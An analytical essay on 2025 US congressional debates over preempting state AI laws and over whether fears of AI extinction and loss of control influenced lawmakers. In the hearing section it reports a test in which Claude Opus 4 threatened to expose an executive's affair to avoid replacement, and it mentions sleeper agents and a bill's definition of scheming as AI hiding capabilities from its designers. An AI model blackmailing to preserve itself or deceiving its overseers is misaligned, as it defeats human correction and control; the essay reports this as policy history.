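In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that do not affect the federal budget out of such bills, and Edward Markey threatened to invoke it against the AI provision in a speech excerpted in *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), from his office. A plain ban on enforcing state laws had no obvious effect on the budget, but a condition on a federal grant did. PBS reported that under the Senate version, only states that backed off AI regulation could get subsidies for broadband internet or AI infrastructure.

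Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk. The last version of the text offered $500 million in new funds through BEAD, the government's $42 billion program to extend broadband. The text allowed a state to turn down its share and keep its AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that states had no real choice, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until it took the new money. The text also let the Commerce Department take back a state's other broadband grants if it accepted any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws.

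### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Cruz, who was leading the effort in the Senate, had few votes to spare. Republicans held 53 seats, and News From The States expected three Republicans, Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, to oppose the moratorium. If every Democrat and no other Republican joined them, the Senate would split 50-50 with Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn on Cruz's side. A motion to remove the provision fails on a tie, so on that rough count her vote would decide the outcome. On June 18, she had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states to denounce the ten-year ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported.

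At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness (Congressional Record, 2025). The exemption for likeness laws mattered in Tennessee, the home of country music, where the ELVIS Act protects singers against AI imitations of their voices.

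To qualify for an exemption, a law had to be "generally applicable," meaning that it could not single out AI, and it could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state law passed to address a problem created by AI would have had difficulty meeting either condition. A coalition of more than 130 organizations pointed out that such laws "burden AI systems by design," and Americans for Responsible Innovation thought that even the ELVIS Act would not qualify. Cantwell gave the example of robocalls. Arkansas has restricted automated telemarketing calls since 1981, but the moratorium would have blocked that law because it treats machines differently from human callers and so is not generally applicable.

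The list of exemptions shows what Cruz thought he had to concede to win votes. He exempted state laws protecting children and performers, but not those against catastrophic risk. New York's legislature had recently passed one such bill, the RAISE Act, which would require developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty harm, and it was awaiting the governor's decision. The R Street Institute, which supported preemption, cited the RAISE Act and a similar bill that California's governor had vetoed in arguing that states should at a minimum not regulate the largest models. Apparently no senator whose vote Cruz needed had insisted on exempting such laws.

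### The collapse and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. Late on June 30 Blackburn called its language "unacceptable." News From The States reported that she objected because it did not go as far as the Kids Online Safety Act in letting states protect children. She joined Cantwell, who had already filed an amendment with Markey to remove the whole provision.

Cruz then told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He said that Trump had called it "terrific" the night before, and he blamed its failure on outside interests, including the Chinese government, California's governor, the head of a teachers' union, and left-wing groups that wanted "woke AI." He did not mention anyone who feared that AI could escape control. He withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate accept Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, since many colleagues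 would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

### The reasons opponents gave

Blackburn gave nearly the same reasons each time. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on AI imitations of performers, and that states were protecting children and entertainers instead. After the vote, she said in a statement from her office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), that the provision could have let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." The mention of conservatives reflects an older complaint that social media companies suppress conservative speech. She did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted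 Congress to first pass its own protections for children and privacy, which could then override state law.

Cantwell made the longest case against the compromise, in a statement listing dozens of state laws, bills and lawsuits at risk, on chatbots, addictive social media feeds, political deepfakes, rents set by algorithm, privacy and robocalls. The list included a New York proposal to make chatbot companies give out suicide hotline information, but not New York's RAISE Act. She did use the word "catastrophic," but for the effect on consumers if a state lost its broadband money. After the vote she again named robocalls and deepfakes, along with self-driving cars, and said that Congress could now write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI." These remarks are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming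 99-1 Vote*.

Markey argued as a civil rights liberal. In the part of his June speech released by his office, he spoke of civil liberties, the tracking of young people online and the environment, and accused Republicans of choosing Big Tech over "kids, families, seniors, and disadvantaged communities." According to the Seattle Medium, he took the 99–1 vote to mean that Congress "will not sell out our kids" for the sake of technology billionaires.

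In a speech that September at the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of the nationalist right, Hawley complained that the ban could have thrown out state laws on pornography and children's safety, and that conservatives had been ready to abandon federalism for Big Tech.

Greene came closest to an argument about catastrophic risk. She objected mainly that the ban violated states' rights, but in the post that the Washington Examiner quoted, she added that nobody could say what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that even the experts were warning of this. Researchers who worry about loss of control also start from the fact that developers cannot predict what their systems will be able to do. But Greene did not say what she thought AI might do, and uncertainty about AI is as good a reason to worry about jobs or fraud as about extinction. When she repeated her objection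 at a House hearing two days later, she again complained that states would lose their right to regulate, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

None of the five members mentioned extinction, loss of control or AI-aided weapons in these statements about the moratorium, and only Greene said anything that leads naturally to those risks.

State officials and outside groups made much the same arguments. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected objections from groups including a dockworkers' union worried about automation, a writers' guild, a church ministry, a highway safety group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns on the dangers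 of advanced AI, but the statement that Cantwell's staff chose to reprint is about children and the ELVIS Act. Staff may have picked the passage that suited them, or the group may have chosen arguments it thought senators would listen to. The public record may therefore understate how many opponents had catastrophic risk in mind, though a concern they left out of their arguments is unlikely to have persuaded anyone else.

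### What 99 votes do not show

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium are a poor measure of what senators thought about AI. By the time they voted, Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, had given up on it and recommended removing it. Republicans risked nothing by supporting Blackburn's amendment. Opposing it would have meant going on the record for a provision that was going to be removed anyway, during a night of votes on other parts of the president's bill. The majority included both Hawley, who wanted much stricter rules for AI companies, and Cruz, who wanted looser ones.

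Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily is self-serving, and the rough count above suggests that the vote would have been close. Still, if he was even partly right, dozens of senators who voted against a moratorium that night would have voted for one a few hours earlier. Leaders in both chambers and the White House had backed a moratorium. The margin reflects how completely the deal had collapsed. It may also reflect how quickly supporters leave a fight they expect to lose, as the writer Anton Leicht suspects of the technology industry's allies on the right.

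Better evidence comes from members who opposed the moratorium while it still had a chance of passing. Blackburn matters most, because her change of mind killed the deal. Her explanation also fits her record, since she had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill against AI imitations of performers long before the moratorium. Her case is strong evidence that concern for children and artists moved the decisive vote, but it is not evidence of any fear of advanced AI.

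It is harder to separate her concern for these groups from her hostility to the companies, because she describes children, singers and conservatives as victims of the same firms. Thierer, whose idea had just been defeated, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had been "the differentiating factor." He may have preferred to blame prejudice rather than the merits of his proposal, but his explanation accounts for why Republicans who agreed about China split over the moratorium, which the arguments about children do not. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, said that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China and that they disagreed only about how. They were divided over whether to trust the companies. AP traced the distrust to social media companies' handling of speech during the COVID-19 pandemic and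 elections, grievances unrelated to what AI could do.

### Bannon's campaign

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser whose podcast, *War Room*, has a large following among the president's supporters, helped turn distrust of the companies into pressure on senators. On the morning of June 30, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of the show to attack the moratorium, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis urged listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists." He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Lutnick, Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI.

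The word "amnesty" was well chosen because conservatives had spent years using it against leniency for illegal immigrants, so listeners knew which side to take before they knew what the provision did. It also implied that the companies were offenders about to escape punishment, which made the argument about their past conduct rather than future AI.

Davis's account of his influence should be treated with some caution, since activists like to take credit for victories. The broadcast aired on the last day of a campaign that had run for weeks, and Cruz said Trump had praised the deal the night before. The broadcast's timing fits Blackburn's reversal that evening, but she never said the calls had changed her mind, and she already had reasons of her own.

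A campaign's slogans can mislead about why people support it. In October, Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence for now. He evidently worried about superintelligence, but he had earlier used his show to promote a campaign about monopolists, either because he thought a message about monopolists would mobilize more people or because he did not separate the two concerns.

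### Hawley and the "common man"

Hawley gave the populist right's fullest argument against AI at the National Conservatism Conference on September 4, 2025, less than two weeks before his hearing on chatbots. Earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly as a matter of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). In 2025, several speakers attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death.

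*Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, presents his central claim that America depends on the worth and liberty of the common man, and that transhumanists deny his worth while AI threatens his liberty. In the full text, Hawley begins the argument with Julian Huxley, the biologist and eugenicist who promoted transhumanism in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us," and Hawley focused on the word "few." He argued that people who want to transcend ordinary human life mean to rule in the common man's place and will have no use for those who live by ordinary labor.

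He then said that the technology companies' smartphones and social media had already moved power "from us to them," and that AI would speed this up by putting millions of people out of work, starting with truckers and other drivers. He ended by predicting a caste system in which genetically modified people rule over the rest with the help of AI.

He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving and giving critical medical advice, and he wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also called for property rights in personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Protecting children should be the "lodestar," he said, citing Meta's chatbot rules and a teenager whom ChatGPT had encouraged to commit suicide. In one sentence, he called for the government to inspect "all of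 these frontier AI systems" to understand what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy." He did not say that the systems might be dangerous in themselves, but he included that claim in a bill he introduced later that month.

### Where transhumanism meets extinction

Hawley and those who warn of extinction start from a similar suspicion that some of the people building AI would accept a future with little place for human beings as they are now. Both believe powerful companies are seriously pursuing superintelligence, which many politicians dismissed as science fiction. Anyone persuaded by either argument would want the government to inspect AI labs, and might want the labs to stop.

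Hawley's concern and the concern about loss of control differ over who ends up in charge. In the future Hawley describes, the technology works, and its owners get the power they wanted and use it on everyone else. In a loss-of-control scenario, the owners are as helpless as the truckers because the system no longer does what anyone tells it to. The two concerns therefore call for different solutions. Research that makes AI reliably obey its developers would reassure someone worried about loss of control, but on Hawley's premises it would give the owners a better tool. Keeping truck driving for humans would protect truckers but wouldn't address the danger from a superintelligent system in a data center.

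The religious part of the speech further separates Hawley's concerns from worries about extinction. Hawley began with the epic of Gilgamesh, the king who searched for a plant that would let him live forever, and drew the moral that human beings are "creatures, not deities." On this view, people would lose something essential by escaping death, even if AI harmed nobody. The writers who did most to establish the case for extinction risk mostly disagreed. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both been transhumanists, and they feared that a badly built AI would destroy a future in which people might live far longer and better than now. Hawley's criticism of the wish to escape death would therefore apply to them too.

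Some people at the conference held both views. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called AI developers "betrayers of our species", traitors to the nation, apostates and a threat to children. He reported that many people there worried about unemployment, families, culture and education even if AI never reached superintelligence. The Christian magazine WORLD, in *The right's looming war over AI*, noted that Hawley was far from the only speaker to denounce transhumanism. A writer in The American Conservative replied that transhumanism was a fringe notion and that conservatives had picked the wrong enemy. The right had no settled opinion on transhumanism or its connection to superintelligence.

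The speech is better evidence of populist motives than of conversion to the argument about extinction, because its case against the tech barons would stand without any reference to superintelligence. But it also shows how close the two positions had become. A senator who already believed that a small elite was building a machine to replace ordinary people did not need to change much to believe that the elite might also lose control of it.

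### The populist left

Left-wing populists described almost the same enemy. In their jobs report, Bernie Sanders's staff blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" for a war on workers, and Sanders proposed remedies meant to shift AI's gains from owners to employees. By February 2026 he was calling AI and robotics part of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026).

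Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, sounded more alarmed. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to carry out much of a spying campaign automatically, he wrote on social media that AI was going to destroy us unless regulating it became a national priority at once. He was reacting to an AI-assisted attack, which falls under catastrophic risk, and his warning did not rest on harm to children or lost jobs. However, a social media post commits a senator to very little.

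Sanders and Hawley could agree that a few rich men should not decide the future of work, but they distrusted those men for different reasons. Conservatives complained of censorship and of Washington overriding the states, while liberals complained of discrimination, pollution and weak unions. Shared distrust of the companies was enough to stop a bill that would have helped them, but passing a law to restrain them would have required agreement on much more.

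### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

In late 2025 House Republicans tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump publicly endorsed the idea. In a November 20 letter, Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their fellow Democrats to vote against the whole bill if it included preemption. The letter is printed in *Senators Markey, Warren Urge Democratic Colleagues to Stand Firm* (2025), from Markey's office. The senators argued that states needed to be free to protect children online, fight deepfakes, slow rises in electricity prices, limit environmental damage from data centers, prevent algorithmic discrimination and safeguard workers. Electricity and data centers had moved up the list since the summer. Catastrophic risk was still missing, even though a defense bill would have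 been a natural place to raise AI-aided weapons.

The attempt failed in early December after objections from both parties, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Another bid to block state AI regulation has failed…for now*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for "other places" to put the measure. Some Republicans objected on federalism grounds. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that Congress should set a minimum standard and let states go further. Leaders dropped the provision before it reached the floor, so there is no roll call to show how many members agreed with her.

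Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, the funds left over for purposes other than building networks. Alan Butler, president of the privacy group EPIC, argued that Trump had no authority to eliminate state laws this way. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress.

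The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules. The draft had to exempt lawful state child-safety protections, along with most state rules on data center infrastructure and on how state governments buy and use AI. The child-safety exemption applied only to the proposed law. The order did not expressly bar the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law or protect that state's broadband funding. It included no exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk, such as the one California had enacted in September.

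Twice in six months, supporters of preemption offered to spare protections for children but not laws about the most advanced models. They would do so a third time in 2026, with a clause on minors in the FRONTIER Act. This is good evidence of which political opposition they feared, since people who want a bill to pass have every reason to find out what could block it. Child safety may also have been the concession the industry minded least, because an age check on a chatbot is a small burden for an AI company compared with a law that could delay its next model.

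In *Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order* (2025), Edward Markey said that the president was serving billionaires at the expense of "our kids, our communities, our workers, and our planet." Six days later, he and ten colleagues introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act to block the order. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025) again mentions children, workers and the planet, and adds marginalized communities. The bill would protect the RAISE Act as fully as any rule about chatbots, and Markey could argue for it without mentioning the RAISE Act's purpose.

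## The case that extinction arguments gained real traction

The best evidence that extinction arguments persuaded members of Congress in 2025 comes from a House hearing in June and a Senate bill in September. A member who asks whether a government might lose control of a superintelligent system has almost certainly heard such an argument, because few constituents raise the subject. Denouncing chatbots or layoffs isn't similar evidence, since a member can do that without having heard any argument about extinction.

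### The Select Committee hearing of June 25, 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates the Chinese government and recommends policy, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. It called its June hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead." In its announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the committee promised to examine how America could outpace China. That topic did not require members to discuss machines escaping human control, so those who did chose to raise it.

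Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised a wide range of worries about AI in a few minutes. According to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he began with a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents. He then discussed Chinese software for identifying Uyghurs, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Finally, he played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as showing humanity's last survivors fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control," and said this nightmare should be a wake-up call for Congress.

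Krishnamoorthi also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI. He announced he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe." That remark is the best evidence that he meant what he said about rogue AI, since someone who only wanted to beat China would have no reason to hold back American models.

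Mark Beall, who lobbied Congress for the AI Policy Network and had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China: the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, and a race toward superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of superintelligent systems whichever country built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test AI for loss of control and for use as a weapon. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he said, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China.

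Beall (2025) warned in his written testimony that superintelligence could bring an "existential crisis," but softened this to "a crisis" when he spoke at the hearing. In the written testimony, he also suggested a treaty with China and compared the moment to the Cuban missile crisis.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless the technology was safe. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) predicted that companies could build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027. He divided the dangers into misuse and accidents.

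On misuse, he reported that an updated DeepSeek model refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while Anthropic's two newest models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic chose the test and competes with DeepSeek, so the comparison deserves some caution, but it does concern a catastrophic risk.

To illustrate accidents, Clark described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive was having an affair and would soon replace it with another system. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI company did similar things in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China," which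 was an odd lesson to draw from an experiment on an American model. His written testimony never mentioned extinction, and his recommendations included tighter controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of AI and faster government adoption of it.

Several members followed up on these warnings. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now." Her word "existential" suggests that she or her staff had read his written testimony. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* printed her question, which is about as close to the standard loss-of-control argument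 as anything a member of Congress said that year.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail experiment and "sleeper agents," AI models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden behavior. Clark replied that companies like his were testing for these problems and publishing what they found, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that a modern AI system in effect writes its own rules instead of following rules written by programmers. He added that AI would soon do its own research and development. This particularly worries researchers who fear loss of control, because each generation of AI could help build a more capable successor faster than people could check it. Clark told Moran that nobody would want a system capable of blackmail to design the next one. When Moran asked what China must not be allowed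 to do, Beall named automated AI research as the red line.

### Two sympathetic readings

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the committee had shown an awareness of AGI "that would have been unthinkable just months ago." It acknowledged that the hearing had focused on beating China, but considered the safety discussion substantive. It also noted a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023, and said its hope for more lasting interest this time might be wishful thinking.

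In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the hearing member by member. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks superintelligence would probably end badly for humanity. He thought the hearing was better than an earlier Senate hearing, which he had found painful to watch. He quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the later hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." But Mowshowitz himself concluded only that "it's a start," and he found that most of the talk was about democracy, authoritarianism and winning.

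Mowshowitz's main complaint was about Clark. He wrote that Anthropic "knows it is worse than you know, and hides this information" because it considers this good strategy. For example, a member asked whether outside testing of AI should be compulsory. (Transformer identified Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as the member who raised outside verification.) Clark answered that it was too early to say, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By Clark's own forecast, powerful AI could arrive only months after that. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have said yes. He also objected that Clark discussed jobs as if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not just warned about them.

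Mowshowitz did not identify any finding that Anthropic was keeping secret, so the charge of hiding information goes further than his evidence. His claim that Clark played down the danger is better supported. Clark's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet Clark did not mention the subject in his testimony to a committee that was evidently willing to hear about it.

An exchange with Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, suggests why Clark was careful. She asked how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest from its staff's links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of the work on AI risk. Clark replied that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race" and make technology people could rely on. A witness with those connections who spoke mainly about extinction might have alienated the Republicans in the room.

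Clark's caution makes the members' remarks more impressive, because they were not just repeating what the best-known AI company at the hearing had told them. Krishnamoorthi had talked about rogue AI before any witness spoke, and Tokuda took up Beall's argument rather than Clark's.

### Fear of AI or fear of China

The transcript lists sixteen committee members as present. Four of them (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Dunn and Moran), two from each party, clearly raised the possibility of AI acting against its makers' wishes or beyond their understanding. Other members used the same terms to describe a different fear.

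Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. That is a reason to build it sooner, whereas Beall's argument about the second race is a reason for no country to build it with current methods. Counting mentions of "superintelligence" in the transcript would treat both men as evidence of the same trend.

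Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, is harder to classify because he may have been afraid of both AI and China. Transformer quoted him as saying that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. But in Mowshowitz's account, the crisis Johnson warned about was a global one that losing the race to China could set off. He also asked whether safety would slow America down. Clark told him that safety helps sales, as seat belts and airbags helped the car industry. Johnson then asked Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist and the third witness, who said that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

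Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, which might appeal to people worried about superintelligence. But he said "the concern is China" and that the aim was to limit what adversaries might do with AI. Even Krishnamoorthi, after playing his clip of the machine uprising, warned that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans.

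The focus on China does not make the concern about loss of control insincere. A Chinese system that escaped its operators would endanger Americans too, and members naturally connect a new threat to the subject of their committee. The focus may also have made it easier for Republicans such as Dunn and Moran to ask about dangerous AI without seeming to want the kind of regulation their president opposed. But it limits what the hearing shows, because most of the remedies members discussed, such as export controls and bans on Chinese models, would slow down China without restricting what American companies could build.

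The chairman's conclusions support the same reading. That week John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, sent a letter setting out his own plan for AI. His committee's summary, *The US Must Win the AI Race*, called for "unleashing American innovators" to build advanced models. At another committee hearing on AI in 2026, André Carson of Indiana said it had been "very clear" from the previous year's hearing, which he had attended, how much was at stake in the competition with China, according to *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, from his office.

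### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, is stronger evidence than anything said at the hearing. It would apply to developers of AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. The Energy Department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

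The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and every covered developer would have to take part. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data, details of how it trained the system, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these requirements. Violating the requirements or the release ban would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

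Department staff would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident." In some tests, people as skilled as real attackers would try to defeat the system's safeguards. Each developer would get a report on the risks found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering possible licenses and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years.

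The bill has a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control. A developer could release its model once it had joined the program and supplied what the department asked for. The bill would not let the department block the release of a model that did badly in the tests. It also would not stop a company from training a dangerous system or using it internally, where it could escape before release. Even so, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary from an industrial security blog, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation, and noted that it included no new money.

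To count as superintelligence under the bill, a system must have human-level ability, the potential to modify itself, and the ability to pursue broad goals by itself for long periods in open-ended settings. A system that someone could easily modify to meet the definition would also count. The definition describes self-modification that gets around human control as "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

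The U.S. Senate text lists these harms as adverse incidents:

- loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy will use AI as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
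- an attempt to bring about any of the above

The bill therefore does list labor markets and civil liberties alongside loss of control. But they share a single item with economic competition, and the "and" in that item could be read to require damage to all three. Loss of control and scheming each have their own item and definition. "Scheming" in this sense comes from AI safety research, and a drafter who cared only about jobs would have had no reason to include it. The bill does not mention children or chatbots, although its sponsors had heard the parents' testimony less than two weeks earlier. On the same day, Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which dealt with the teenagers' deaths. Hawley apparently saw the two problems as separate enough to need separate bills.

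The senators promoted the bill differently. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quoted Hawley as saying that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI." Blumenthal cited threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned superintelligence in the quoted statements. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, came closer when he said that Congress had to get serious if AI could "supersede human intelligence," but he also mentioned families and workers.

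The bill went further than the press release, whereas politicians often promise more in a press release than their bill would deliver. The senators may have thought that voters and colleagues would respond better to jobs than to superintelligence. Staff or outside advocates may also have written the more unusual provisions, and the senators may have cared less about them. In June, Beall had asked a House committee for classified tests of loss of control and weaponization, which the September bill would have created. The resemblance does not prove that he influenced the text, but it suggests that whoever wrote it was receiving proposals from people worried about superintelligence.

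The bill suggests a bigger change of view for Hawley than for Blumenthal, who had already spoken about human extinction in July 2023. Hawley had listed near-term worries in May 2023, but now he was asking the government to study the nationalization of superintelligence. Yet his remarks a year later about holding companies accountable instead of discussing "the end of the world" suggest that he never made extinction his main argument.

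### A book and a statement

The extinction argument got much more publicity in the autumn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, the day the parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee. They argued that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. They wrote that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

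The book is weak evidence of influence on Congress in 2025. It came out only thirteen days before the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, probably too late to shape it. Congress had also heard its central argument before then, since Beall told Moran in June that engineers grow AI rather than build it. A bestseller may have made the subject easier to raise afterwards, but the two main examples of traction do not depend on it.

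In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice on the left, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

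These names show that opposition to superintelligence could cross party lines, which matters to a legislator deciding whether it is safe to speak. But Bannon, Rice and Mullen had all left government and would not have to vote on a ban. The Statement's clearest effect on Congress came in 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a halt to data center construction. Their bill cites the Statement among its reasons, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), also quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out, alongside complaints about surveillance and a data center's demand for electricity.

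Advocates also met privately with legislators, for example in briefings by the campaign group ControlAI. Such meetings leave little public record, so members may have taken the extinction argument more seriously than they said publicly.

### What members did next

Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act is the simplest test of whether the June hearing had any effect. His promise of a bill excited people who worried about AI. While he was still working on it, the LessWrong forum post *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!* urged readers to help. Mowshowitz agreed that the idea was common sense, but pointed out that nobody knew how to make AGI share human values or obey human laws. A strict version of the bill would therefore have banned the release of AGI until somebody solved this, which would have set Krishnamoorthi against every leading AI company.

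Krishnamoorthi appears never to have introduced the bill about machines escaping control, which had no text or Republican partner when he announced it on the morning of the hearing. Steptoe's selective tracker for January 2026 does not include it. Neither does a September 2026 list of AI bills in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), although such a bill would have been especially newsworthy then. By contrast, he and Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, a ban on federal use of Chinese and Russian AI, the same day he announced it. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, sponsored a Senate version.

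The other members who had asked about loss of control did little more in 2025. Dunn, who had wondered whether an AI might use his bank information against him, joined Ted Lieu in November on a bill to raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Steptoe's tracker lists no bill led by Tokuda or Moran. Some legislators who were not at the hearing proposed measures that would help with advanced AI. In December, for instance, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill offering prizes for research on how AI models work internally and how to make them resist attack. The bill could help prevent a loss of control, but it would also appeal to a senator who just wanted more reliable software.

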